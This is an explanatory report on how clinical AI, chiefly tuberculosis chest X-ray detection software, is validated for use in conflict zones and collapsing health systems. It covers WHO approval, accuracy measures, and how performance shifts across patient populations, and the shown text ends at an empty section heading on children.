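# Validating clinical AI in conflict zones and collapsing health systems

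## What is clinical AI used for in crises, and what does validating it mean?

Clinical AI is software, trained on many examples, that helps health workers diagnose or treat patients. Aid organisations and health ministries now use it in crisis settings, places where war, displacement or the collapse of funding has broken the normal health service. Most of this software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that kills more than 1.2 million people a year. Validating the software means finding out whether its answers are right for the patients who get them, and whether those patients end up better off. Both are hard to establish where there are few doctors or laboratory tests and patients may have left by the following month.

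The district hospital in Batangafo, in the north of the Central African Republic, uses a program called CAD4TB to help diagnose tuberculosis. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) equipped the hospital with the software in 2024, in a country that has been through more than a decade of civil war. When a patient has weight loss, night sweats or fever and the doctor suspects tuberculosis, a technician takes a chest X-ray and runs it through the program. CAD4TB looks for cavities, cloudy patches and fluid around the lungs, colours the suspicious areas red and gives the image a score. If the score is above 40, the patient has a confirmatory test, normally on sputum, the mucus coughed up from deep in the lungs. Patients who test positive start six months of treatment, beginning with a combination of four antibiotics, and have another sputum test after two months to check for remaining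 bacteria. According to MSF's *Use of AI to Support TB Diagnosis in Batangafo, CAR*, staff have the score in under 30 minutes, soon enough to isolate a likely case, and the doctor has the final say throughout.

### The kinds of software in use

CAD4TB is computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which reads a chest X-ray and scores how much it looks like tuberculosis. The score usually runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 (Min, Halton and colleagues, *Scanned*, 2025). The confirmatory test is usually Xpert (short for GeneXpert), a molecular test for tuberculosis bacteria in sputum.

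Programmes use CAD either to sort patients whom a doctor already suspects of having tuberculosis, as at Batangafo, or to screen whole communities, sick or not. In Nigeria's displacement camps, mobile teams offer X-rays alongside tests for HIV, malaria and hepatitis, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) reports that more than 13% of the people they found with tuberculosis had no symptoms. The Kenya Red Cross programme at the Kakuma refugee camp, the subject of *New Frontiers in TB Control* (2026), takes people with symptoms and the contacts of known patients. Who is tested affects accuracy, because tuberculosis is much more common among coughing patients than in a camp as a whole.

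Laboratories lack specialists too. MSF's phone app Antibiogo reads antibiotic susceptibility tests, in which a technician grows a patient's bacteria on a plate around small discs of antibiotic and measures the clear ring where each drug stopped the growth. The app measures the rings from a photograph and applies published guidelines to interpret them. It works offline, and according to the MSF Foundation all MSF laboratories now have it. ICARS, the International Centre for Antimicrobial Resistance Solutions, supported an independent evaluation in 2024. ICARS's *Evaluation of Antibiogo* describes a design in which a single trained technician took the app's readings and the evaluators compared them with manual measurements at a European reference laboratory. This design tests the app with a trained user under standard conditions, not in a busy field laboratory with poor light.

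Language-model assistants, which answer in prose as ChatGPT does, have much less evidence behind them. Tech.eu's *Rhazes AI launches first clinical assistant pilot in a conflict zone* (2025) covers a pilot at Al Hamshari Hospital in Lebanon, where many of the mostly Palestinian doctors see 60 or more patients a day and spend much of their time on paperwork. Its claims about the product come from the company. *Building a Tactical Medical Chatbot for Conflict and Low-Resource Settings* (Hassan, He and Peng, 2026) reviews 90 days of use of a chatbot that gives treatment protocols to frontline responders. People used it mostly for bleeding control, which shows demand but is little evidence that the advice was correct or that anyone followed it.

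A larger comparison comes from Rwanda, a stable low-income country. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts and compared the answers of five models, all since superseded, with those of local clinicians. However, these workers have a functioning health service to support them, and a good written answer does not show that a patient would recover.

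Tuberculosis software has far more evidence behind it than any of these, mostly for practical reasons. The disease is visible on an X-ray, and hospitals hold many X-rays labelled ill or not ill, which a program can learn from. In Michigan Public's *AI steps in to detect the world's deadliest infectious disease* (2025), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay says she built a model for a hospital in Sri Lanka in a few months for less than $50,000. A sputum test can also check an X-ray score within hours, while no laboratory test can check a chatbot's advice on a wound.

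Need and funding also drove the spread of AI screening for tuberculosis. Some countries have fewer than five radiologists. Over 80 low- and middle-income countries now use AI to screen for the disease, and the Global Fund, a large international funder of tuberculosis programmes, has put close to $200 million into this screening in four years. The fund's director mentions refugee camps in Chad where no radiologist is available and the software alone reads the image.

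### Measures of accuracy

Every accuracy figure compares the software with a reference standard, the best available test of who has the disease. For tuberculosis this is usually Xpert or a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from sputum. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

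Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, the score above which a person goes for a confirmatory test (40 at Batangafo). Lowering it catches more of the ill but also sends more healthy people to the laboratory. Any product can reach a high sensitivity by flagging nearly everybody, so a sensitivity figure can't be interpreted without the specificity at the same threshold.

The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes accuracy across all thresholds on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A high AUC means that the software ranks people well, but not that 40 is the right threshold for a given clinic.

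A doctor with a flagged patient in the room needs yet another number: the positive predictive value, or the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on the software and also on prevalence, the share of those X-rayed who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

According to *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, the targets for CAD products were 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity when the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended CAD in 2021. The table shows the results if a product meets both targets exactly and a programme X-rays 10,000 people, first where 5% of them are ill and then where 0.5% are.

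| Of 10,000 people screened | 5% prevalence | 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 500 | 50 |
| Ill people whom the software flags | 450 | 45 |
| Ill people whom it misses | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy people whom it flags | 2,850 | 2,985 |
| Confirmatory tests needed | 3,300 | 3,030 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| Tests for each true case | about 7 | about 67 |

The software performs equally well in both columns, but a flagged person has a one-in-seven chance of disease in the first and about a one-in-67 chance in the second. The referral rate, the share of screened people sent for a confirmatory test, falls only from 33% to 30%, so a manager who watched that number alone would not notice that flagged people are much less likely to have the disease.

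When prevalence is low, the confirmatory test's false positives also make up a larger share of diagnoses. If that test were wrongly positive in 1% of healthy people, the programme in the right-hand column would start about 30 healthy people on six months of antibiotics, along with at most 45 who needed them. In the left-hand column, the same error rate would produce about 29 wrong diagnoses and 450 right ones.

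Half a percent is a realistic figure for screening a general population. Between July 2025 and March 2026, a programme in the slums of Delhi, which are poor but stable, X-rayed 168,568 residents regardless of symptoms. The software flagged 18,377 of them, 16,866 of those took a molecular test, and 877 had tuberculosis. That is 5.2% of those tested and 0.52% of everyone screened, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). A larger share of tests found tuberculosis than in the example because the programme flagged only 11% of people, which implies a specificity of roughly 90%.

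The software's sensitivity is unknown because the programme offered sputum tests only to people the software flagged. Nobody knows how many of the other 150,000 were ill. The 877 cases the software found could be 90% of about 970 ill people, or half of about 1,750.

### Three meanings of validation

People who call a product "validated" may mean that it was accurate on stored images, that it is accurate in local use, or that it improves patients' health. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

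To measure accuracy on stored images, researchers run the software on archived X-rays that already have test results on file, then compare its readings with those results. The method is cheap and quick, exposes no patient to the software's mistakes, and allows several products to be tested on the same images. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* is a study of this kind. In another, *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, Gelaw, Kik and colleagues (2023) used images from the medical screening of migrants and compared three products with both laboratory results and radiologists' readings. These two comparisons measure different things, because a product can agree closely with radiologists and share their mistakes.

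Stored images also let researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results. In *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) used 1,890 X-rays from a stable setting where HIV is common and picked the score at which sensitivity matched WHO's target. The product therefore meets that target by construction, and the informative result is its specificity at that score. A clinic that uses the same score on new patients is not guaranteed the same sensitivity or specificity.

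Local validation measures the software's accuracy on the patients and equipment where it is used. It needs new patients, the local X-ray machine and a reference test for at least some of the people the software did not flag. The results can differ from those on stored images because, as *Prospective Multi-Site Validation* notes, performance varies with how many patients have HIV and how many have been treated for tuberculosis before. Patients can also differ in age. WHO's endorsement, as Min and colleagues described it in March 2025, covers people aged 15 and over, but a screening programme in Mali also uses the software on children's X-rays, according to an NPR story republished by Michigan Public.

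Many field studies that look like local validation measure something else. In Tondo, a crowded district of Manila that is not a war zone, MSF screened 14,739 people and adjusted the threshold as results came in. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) reports 633 cases, a screening yield (confirmed cases as a share of everyone screened) of 4.3%. Those figures are useful for running a programme but, like Delhi's, they leave sensitivity unknown. Petros Isaakidis, an MSF research adviser, says in MSF's *Far from Bangui, AI helps screen for tuberculosis* (2026) that the charity often tests innovations with feasibility and acceptability studies. These test whether staff can run the software and whether people will accept it, not whether its results are correct.

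Showing an effect on patients' health is harder still, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the software. At Batangafo the software helped to find 90 of the 203 people diagnosed in 2025, but doctors there already suspected tuberculosis in the patients they sent for an X-ray, and might have found many of the 90 without it. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, notes that the world has become better at finding people with tuberculosis since WHO's recommendation in 2021. But health services were also recovering from the Covid-19 pandemic in those years, among other changes, so the trend is weak evidence that the software helped.

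Accuracy alone does not determine whether software benefits patients. Accurate software helps nobody if the antibiotics do not arrive, and Barzilay herself asks whether there will be treatment for everyone it identifies. Even mediocre software may help where there would otherwise be no reader, which is Sands's main argument for using it.

Crisis settings make all of this harder. Where war has changed who comes to the clinic and which machine takes the images, the patients, images or disease are likely to differ from those the software was built and tested on, a problem called distribution shift. Follow-up is often missing, so the people whom the software wrongly cleared are never counted. Staff are so scarce that there may be nobody qualified to notice a wrong score. Donors also often choose the product. When the International Organization for Migration announced AI-read X-rays for migrants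 in East Africa, the supplier, Qure.ai, was already part of the partnership, according to UNRIC, a United Nations information office.

### What the 2026 reviews counted

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the research on AI in emergencies includes any of these tests. In the largest count, *AI in Disaster Medicine*, Peralta, Msheik and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2026 and included 168 studies. Thirteen (7.7%) reported external validation, meaning a test on data or cases from outside the development work. Two reported a prospective test in the real world, and 34 reported no validation or did not specify any. Very little of the research came from Africa.

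Neither of the two prospective studies concerned diagnosis. One was a pilot of a drone for viewing major accidents, and the other was an observational study of a communication system for mass-casualty incidents. The review defined AI broadly enough to include flood forecasts and ambulance routing, so its percentages describe a related field better than they describe X-ray software. The pattern is similar in ordinary emergency care, where fewer than 15% of the 236 publications in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* reported a system in working clinical use.

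*From innovation to implementation* (Jose, Mueen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 records on AI in humanitarian work, 57 of them scholarly papers and 17 reports from organisations such as UN agencies. Fifty described prototypes or tests on historical data, three described a pilot and nine described a system in operation. Seven of those nine came from the organisations' own reports, so the bodies running the systems were mostly also the ones describing them. Only three of the 57 scholarly papers dealt with conflict or displacement. They covered misinformation, damage to infrastructure and movements of people, and none tested a diagnostic tool on patients.

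Both reviews searched for disasters and emergencies, and tuberculosis is a slow epidemic, so most studies of CAD in camps are in the tuberculosis literature and are not included in these counts. The review closest to the subject is *The role of AI and digital technologies in access to diagnostics*, by Abreu Lopes, Thu and colleagues. It covers crisis-prone areas and concentrates on the border between Thailand and Myanmar, where displaced people are arriving as foreign aid ends. The abstract does not give the number of studies. The obstacles it lists are too little good training data, unreliable electricity and internet, health workers unfamiliar with AI, and software whose reasoning nobody on site can inspect. Jiang, in *Public Health Under Fire*, also starts from power cuts and network failures, and argues that software for war zones should work offline by default and that developers should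 evaluate it on the tasks it will perform there.

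## What did the international evaluation of tuberculosis software test?

Because there is so little research from crisis settings, WHO's approval is often an aid organisation's main assurance about a CAD product. WHO bases this approval on a product's accuracy on stored images, the cheapest of the three kinds of validation. It recommended this type of software in 2021, approved six products in 2025, and in 2026 opened a fuller assessment that also covers how a maker builds, updates and monitors its software.

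### The 2021 recommendation

WHO's guidelines allow programmes to use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, in populations where WHO recommends tuberculosis screening. They cover both screening and triage, which is WHO's word for sorting patients who have come for care, as at Batangafo. WHO (2021) made the recommendation conditional, the weaker of its two grades, and rated the evidence as low-certainty. WHO (2025) repeated the conditional recommendation in guidelines on tuberculosis and the illnesses that often accompany it.

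The evidence came from three independent evaluations of the same three products: CAD4TB version 6 from Delft Imaging, Lunit Insight CXR, and qXR version 2 from Qure.ai. These were the only products that had a CE mark, which shows conformity with European rules, by January 2020. WHO's expert panel wanted evaluations to use a standard set of X-rays from suitable patients with known diagnoses. It also wanted those images kept away from developers, because software trained on the test images can do well on them and badly on other patients' X-rays. The panel judged the results without seeing the brand names.

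Each program's threshold was the score that 90% of the people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis reached. The panel compared each program's specificity at that threshold with the performance of human readers in the same studies.

The evaluation therefore fixed every product's sensitivity at 90%, as the Lusaka study did, and the thresholds that produced it are specific to those images. WHO expected that screening might need a different threshold from triage to reach the same accuracy, and might not reach it at all. Screening finds disease at an earlier stage, when it shows less clearly on an X-ray. Tuberculosis is also rarer in screening, typically affecting under 5% of those X-rayed, compared with 10–20% in triage.

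WHO could not combine the results into one average because the methods differed, so the panel compared ranges of accuracy instead. Accuracy varied between places for both the software and the human readers. The two ranges overlapped substantially, and the panel concluded that there was little difference between the software and the readers.

Overlapping ranges are fairly weak evidence of equal accuracy. Suppose readers' specificity ran from 50% to 80% across three places and the software's from 45% to 75%. The ranges would mostly overlap, yet the software could be five percentage points worse in all three. The panel argued, however, that the comparison may have understated what the software adds, because in many clinics a general practitioner with no training in radiology reads the X-rays, probably less well than the readers in the studies did. The software might add even more in a camp with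 no reader. The fair comparison there is with what staff would do without an X-ray, such as asking about symptoms, but the panel compared the software with readers.

WHO extended the recommendation to any brand that an outside validation showed to be no worse than the three products reviewed in 2020. It also set limits that matter in damaged hospitals. The recommendation covers digital X-rays taken from the front or the back, and it is unknown whether it holds for film. It may not apply to tuberculosis outside the lungs, or to cases diagnosed without laboratory proof, because the evidence concerned only confirmed disease. Doctors who run out of sputum tests have to make more diagnoses without that proof.

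### The six approved products

The "no worse" condition left buyers with a practical problem, because by 2024 the makers of all three products had released new versions and many other brands were on sale for the same purpose. A health ministry comparing them had no WHO verdict on the version it was being offered.

In 2024, WHO therefore invited any manufacturer to submit its software. FIND, a Geneva foundation that works on diagnostic tests, assessed the submissions on its own image library. WHO's advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics considered the results in January 2025. In June, WHO announced that six products had met its performance standards for screening people aged 15 and over, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), reposted by the European AIDS Treatment Group.

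WHO did not name the six in that announcement or say how many products had failed. FIND's full report is an annex to WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), and has separate chapters of results for community screening and for screening in health facilities. As WHO explained in 2021, a product can do well among people who come to a clinic and less well among people whom a mobile team finds at home. Results from the two chapters are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same version of the same product, and a buyer planning to screen a camp should look at the community results.

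A product that failed, or whose maker did not apply, has no WHO endorsement. This makes it ineligible for the assessment that WHO opened in 2026, but not illegal to sell or use.

The process relies heavily on an image library. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes almost 20,000 chest X-rays from several countries in five of WHO's regions. FIND took the images from published research cohorts, keeps them on a secure platform and removes developers' access while it evaluates their products. The images come mostly from low- and middle-income countries, and each has a diagnosis from laboratory tests, clinical findings or expert readers, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field.

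Keeping the images secret protects the test from the most obvious form of cheating. It protects less well against slow leakage, because FIND built the platform for repeated evaluations, and a maker that learns which of its versions scored higher also learns something about the images. Even so, the evaluation provides much stronger evidence than a company's test on images it chose itself. According to the review, such company tests can overstate accuracy, as can tests on collections to which researchers have added extra patients with the disease. Real screening finds more people with early or ambiguous signs.

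It is unclear whether any of the images came from a crisis setting, because the description of the library doesn't list the countries or give a count for each site. The "five WHO regions" could include places at war; the African region, for example, contains both South Africa and the Central African Republic. But crisis settings are unlikely to have supplied a large share of the images, because FIND drew on published cohorts. A published cohort needs a research team that can recruit people, keep records, take usable X-rays and give everyone a reliable sputum test, and war usually destroys those things first. Even if some images did come from such places, nobody could calculate accuracy for crisis patients without knowing which images were theirs.

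The advisory group included a member from FIND, which had run the tests. But FIND does not make the software, and the independence buyers most need is from the manufacturers.

### The target of 90% and 70%

Manufacturers and researchers often measure CAD against another WHO standard, the target product profile, which is easy to confuse with approval. A target product profile describes for developers what a future test should achieve. WHO published its first profiles for the early detection of tuberculosis in 2014, and the familiar targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity come from the older generation of profiles. WHO based its 2021 recommendation instead on a comparison with human readers, who do not always meet those targets either.

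So software can be good enough for WHO's recommendation and still miss WHO's target. Scott et al. (2025), funded by the South African Medical Research Council, evaluated CAD in community screening outside a crisis setting. It did not reach 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and it did worse in some groups of patients. They also calculated that using CAD to decide whom to test could save money but would find fewer cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the programme's budget and on what happens to the people it misses.

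In August 2025 WHO replaced the 2014 profiles, which predate most of the software now in use and the spread of portable digital X-ray machines. The new profiles are not tied to any technology, so an X-ray program, a blood test and a cough recorder would all face the same criteria. They define three types of screening tool for different settings, and WHO's experts used models of accuracy and cost to write them. WHO (2025) named the lack of tools that are both cheap and highly accurate as the main obstacle to screening on the scale needed. Since the profiles have changed, a supplier who advertises in 2026 that a product "meets the WHO target" should say which target it met and in which patients.

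### Prequalification

WHO's third check, prequalification, examines the manufacturer as well as the product. WHO already prequalifies medical tests and male circumcision devices. A product that passes joins a list that UN agencies, purchasing organisations, donors and national regulators use as a reference, according to Europa Press' *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026). On 25 September 2026 WHO (2026) announced that it was extending the programme to tuberculosis screening software, condoms and intrauterine devices.

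The extension lets makers apply but does not itself put any of the six approved products on the list. WHO describes its assessment of CAD as a pilot. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, software is eligible only if WHO's tuberculosis department has already endorsed it and its maker intends it to replace a human reader rather than assist a radiologist.

A draft technical specification from February 2024 lists what a software maker would have to supply. Some of it is standard for medical devices: a certified quality system, proof of marketing approval elsewhere, and a record of safety incidents and corrective actions. The clinical requirements go further than the 2021 review. The maker would have to test the software on data independent of the training data, with patients from at least two WHO regions, and provide separate evidence on screening and on triage (WHO, 2024).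 The patients should include people with HIV, people who have had tuberculosis before, people with low body weight, smokers, and a range of ages from 15 up.

The reference standard is laboratory proof from a culture or a WHO-recommended molecular test, with a second comparison against the clinical picture. Measuring only how often the software agrees with radiologists is not enough. A study must compare the accuracy of the software with that of at least three radiologists on the same patients.

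The sample sizes in the draft show why few crisis programmes could produce such evidence themselves. For a study of triage, where the draft assumes that 10% of patients have tuberculosis, it recommends more than 3,100 participants. For a study of screening, with an assumed 2%, it recommends more than 15,350. Multiplying out gives almost the same number of ill people each time, 310 and 307. The number of ill people determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity:

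margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of ill people)

With a sensitivity of 90% and 307 ill people, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true sensitivity probably lies between roughly 87% and 93%. If only 0.5% of people had tuberculosis, as in general screening, a study would need about 61,000 participants to include 307 ill people. The programme in Delhi X-rayed nearly three times that many people but did not test those the software cleared.

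The draft prefers studies that recruit new patients, but makers who can justify it may fill some of the gap with stored images from at least 760 people with confirmed tuberculosis and more than 1,500 without it. Its language on field testing is softer. Makers "should consider" at least one study in a low- or middle-income country, with the staff who would use the software, that follows patients from recruitment to the decision about treatment. This is the requirement closest to local validation, though a maker could presumably argue against doing such a study.

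Other parts of the draft are more relevant to field hospitals. Makers must consider heat, dust, altitude, unstable electricity and poor networks when they assess risks, and must report how the software performs both offline and online. The software must warn the user when an image is too poor to read. It should accept images in DICOM, the standard medical format, because compression into an ordinary JPEG can lose important detail. It does not have to read scanned film, so prequalification does not help a hospital whose only X-ray machine uses film.

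The draft also assumes that a trained radiographer operates the machine and recognises a bad image or a foreign object in the chest. The software replaces only the radiologist. A place that has lost its radiographers too no longer meets the conditions under which a maker proved its software safe.

WHO prequalification does not require makers to show that patients benefit, which is one of the three kinds of validation and which WHO calls clinical utility. WHO assigns those studies to programme managers and health ministries, on the grounds that the answer depends on the local population and on what other services exist. That is reasonable in a country with a working ministry, but in a crisis setting there may be no one to do the studies.

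### What approval leaves to the user

The 2025 approval shows that a version of a product met WHO's standard on FIND's images from people aged 15 and over, in a test the manufacturer did not run. This is enough to rule out a bad product, but the programme using it still has several decisions to make.

WHO recommends the software on condition that anyone it flags has a confirmatory test before starting treatment. Without that test, a screening programme would treat mostly healthy people. The refugee camps in Chad where software alone reads the X-ray fall within WHO's recommendation as long as a sputum test follows. A low score doesn't mean a patient is healthy. The 2021 panel had no data on how well the software tells tuberculosis from other lung diseases, and a patient with pneumonia may need treatment whatever the score.

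The programme also has to choose the threshold. The maker recommends one, but WHO advises programmes to set their own from local data, and the toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* gives a method. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, WHO's guidance also calls for a short study on ordinary patients to confirm that the chosen threshold reaches the intended sensitivity, and to measure the resulting specificity and number of confirmatory tests.

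An updated version of the software may score the same X-ray differently, so a cut-off of 40 may send more or fewer people to the laboratory than before. The review recommends that programmes record which version they use and check its accuracy again after any substantial change, but programmes that receive updates automatically over the internet may not notice the change. Under the draft specification, the maker must also explain why evidence from an older version still holds for the one on sale.

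The recommendation excludes children under 15 because there is too little evidence on how accurate the software is for them or whether it helps them. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* explains that children with tuberculosis often have swollen lymph nodes in the chest or faint, non-specific changes, which are harder to detect than the cavities common in adults. Programmes that run children's X-rays through the software, as the one in Mali does, therefore lack support from WHO's evidence. This is a large gap in a displaced population with many children. Under the draft specification, a maker would have to test whether the software checks a patient's age against its intended use, so a prequalified product might at least warn the operator when a patient is too young.

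Finally, users are left to account for their local population. In its 2021 guidance, WHO listed the software's accuracy by HIV status, age, sex, smoking and earlier tuberculosis as a gap in the evidence. It wanted this gap filled so that programmes could adjust the software to their own patients.

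## Does accuracy hold when patients, disease and equipment change?

Accuracy often changes enough to matter to patients. A product that ranks first in one comparison can rank seventh in another, and a threshold that detects 90% of people with tuberculosis in one country can detect fewer than two-thirds in another. Since 2021, researchers have filled much of the gap that WHO identified for adults in stable countries, but hardly any of it for people in crisis settings.

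Distribution shift can mean a change in how common the disease is, in who the patients are, or in the images. A change in prevalence mainly alters how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. Changes in the patients or images can alter sensitivity and specificity.

### When tuberculosis becomes more or less common

Suppose that people flee to an overcrowded camp and tuberculosis there becomes twice as common. The software's sensitivity will not change if the newly ill have lungs that look like those of earlier patients, because the same share of them will score above the threshold. Specificity also stays the same, because it is calculated only from people without tuberculosis. But the positive predictive value rises.

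Researchers can include a larger share of ill people in a study than a screening programme would find without distorting sensitivity or specificity, as long as the people they choose resemble the ill and healthy people the programme would screen. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) used X-rays from a national survey in South Africa, a stable country where both tuberculosis and HIV are common. The researchers included all 258 people with confirmed disease and 516 randomly chosen people without it, so a third of their sample was ill, far more than in any real screening programme. A positive predictive value taken straight from this sample would be much too high, so they calculated the number of confirmatory tests separately, for a model population in which 2% had the disease.

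Prevalence seldom changes alone. A team that moves from testing patients with a cough to screening a whole camp will also see milder disease, as WHO warned in 2021. In Kenya's 2016 national survey, 158 of the 298 people with confirmed tuberculosis did not have a cough that had lasted more than two weeks. In the South African sample, 148 of the 258 had an abnormal X-ray and no symptoms. War could also have the opposite effect, though nobody seems to have measured it. If clinics close for a year, patients may arrive late with large cavities that any software would detect, and sensitivity would look better than it did before the fighting.

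### HIV, age and scarred lungs

The software scores visible lung damage, so it can miss tuberculosis in people whose X-rays show little, which lowers sensitivity. HIV is the main example, because a weakened immune system produces less of the inflammation and fewer of the cavities that show up on an X-ray. The software can also flag people without tuberculosis whose lungs look diseased, which lowers specificity. Scars from earlier tuberculosis cause these false positives, and other lung disease that builds up with age may too.

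The best recent evidence on both comes from *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven products on the X-rays of 3,901 adults with at least two weeks of cough. The patients had come to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. These were ordinary clinics, not crisis settings. At the threshold where each product found 90% of the people with tuberculosis, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Only CAD4TB, which did best, qXR and INSIGHT CXR passed the 70% target, and these were the three brands WHO had reviewed for its 2021 recommendation. Among 100 coughing patients without tuberculosis, the most specific product would lead to about 27 unnecessary sputum tests and the least specific to about 69.

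Accuracy also differed between countries and between groups of patients. Most of the differences shrank when the researchers gave each country and group its own threshold. The exceptions were people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, and people with a history of tuberculosis. In this study, 12.9% of the patients had HIV and 21.2% had a history of tuberculosis.

A new threshold can correct some losses of accuracy but not others, depending on how the scores are distributed. If a local X-ray machine adds ten points to everybody's score, raising the threshold by ten restores the old accuracy exactly. The AUC doesn't change, because the software still ranks ill people above healthy ones as well as before. But if healthy people with old scars score as high as people with active disease, raising the threshold misses more ill people and lowering it flags more healthy ones, so no threshold restores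 the old accuracy.

In the South African data, qXR was less accurate among people who had had tuberculosis before. Among people who had never had it, Qin and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.14 to find 90% of cases, and specificity was 66.2%. Among those with earlier tuberculosis, a threshold of 0.34 still found 90% of cases, but specificity was only 33.0%. Even with a threshold set for their group, two in three former patients who were now free of the disease would have gone for a sputum test.

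A product's overall specificity can change with the mix of patients, even when the software and threshold stay the same. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR's specificity in South Africa was 87.3% in people without earlier tuberculosis and 37.3% in people with it. If 3% of the healthy people a programme screens have had the disease, roughly the share in Kenya's survey, these figures give an overall specificity of 86%. It would fall to 77% if the share were 21%, as in the seven-country clinics, and to 67% if it were 40%. A place where years of war have interrupted many people's treatment could plausibly have unusually many former patients, though this is a guess.

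Qin and colleagues tested 12 products. Lunit's INSIGHT CXR had the highest AUC, 0.902, and three products fell below 0.8. At about 90% sensitivity, none reached 70% specificity, although INSIGHT CXR and Nexus came within three percentage points. CAD4TB ranked seventh, with 55.7% specificity, but came first in the later seven-country study. A ministry that chose the top-ranked product would have picked a different one depending on which study it used.

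Eleven of the 12 products did worse in people aged 55 or over than in those under 35, and several did worse in people with earlier tuberculosis. The AUC was also generally lower in people with HIV, but the difference was not statistically significant for any product. This is weak reassurance because only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV, and the researchers warn that their subgroups were small. The seven-country study included about 500 people with HIV, and a separate threshold did not solve the problem.

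Human readers also struggle with scarred lungs. Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, ran CAD4TB on the X-rays of 61,848 people from the Kenyan survey and found the lowest specificity in older people and those with earlier tuberculosis. Clinical officers in the same survey, who had a week of intensive training in reading chest X-rays, had a specificity of 89.2% overall but 54.1% among people who had already been treated. A camp that replaces the software with human readers because of its false alarms in former patients may get just as many.

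### The same product in four populations

All of these studies used CAD4TB, as did Gelaw and colleagues' study of migrants bound for the United States. Comparing them shows how much CAD4TB's results depend on who counts as healthy.

| People X-rayed | Who counted as healthy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, general population (Mungai and colleagues) | Everyone without tuberculosis, most of them well | 95% | 83.3% |
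| Seven countries, clinic patients (Worodria and colleagues) | People with a long cough but no tuberculosis | 90% | 73.5% |
| South Africa, national survey (Qin and colleagues) | People with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray but negative sputum tests | 89.9% | 55.7% |
| Migrants bound for the US (Gelaw and colleagues) | Mostly people whose X-ray had looked suspicious but whose sputum grew nothing | 92.0% | 23.0% |

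The studies did not all use the same version of the software, which explains some of the spread, but specificity also falls steadily as the people without tuberculosis look sicker. Among the migrants, 91% of those without tuberculosis had an abnormal X-ray, because doctors had normally asked for sputum only when something looked wrong. Expert radiologists reading the same images had a specificity of 13.7%. The software's specificity of 23% fairly describes its performance on this hard sample, but it is a poor prediction for a camp where most people are well. The Kenyan figure would overstate the software's specificity in a place where many people without tuberculosis have pneumonia or lungs damaged by smoke. That figure also depends on a statistical model, because only about one participant in seven gave sputum and the researchers had to estimate how many of the others were ill.

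Thresholds transfer poorly between populations for the same reasons. In Kenya, Mungai and colleagues had to set the threshold at 55 for CAD4TB version 6 to find 95% of cases. Among the migrants, the same version found 92.0% of cases at a threshold of 46 and 61.7% at 59, so at 55 it would have found a percentage between those two. In an earlier evaluation of people whom doctors already suspected of having tuberculosis, version 7 found 90% of cases at a threshold of 50. In the South African survey, it found 64.0% at the same threshold.

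If Batangafo's hospital runs version 7, its threshold of 40 would have found between 64% and 81% of the South African cases. This range is not an estimate for Batangafo, where patients already have symptoms and their disease is probably easier to see. But nobody can tell from the threshold alone how many cases the hospital misses. Thresholds suggested by manufacturers can find an even smaller share of cases. qXR's routine threshold at the time, 0.55, found 56.7% of the migrants with tuberculosis.

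The migrant study also comes closest to evidence on displaced people, since 57.5% of those with laboratory results were refugees. All three products seemed to do slightly better in refugees than in other migrants, but the margins of error overlapped. The refugees were on their way to resettlement and had scheduled medical examinations at a centre run by the International Organization for Migration. Of the 1,769 people in the study, only 17 came from the Middle East and 18 were known to have HIV. People who recently walked across a border, hungry and perhaps partway through tuberculosis treatment, may be quite different.

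### Children

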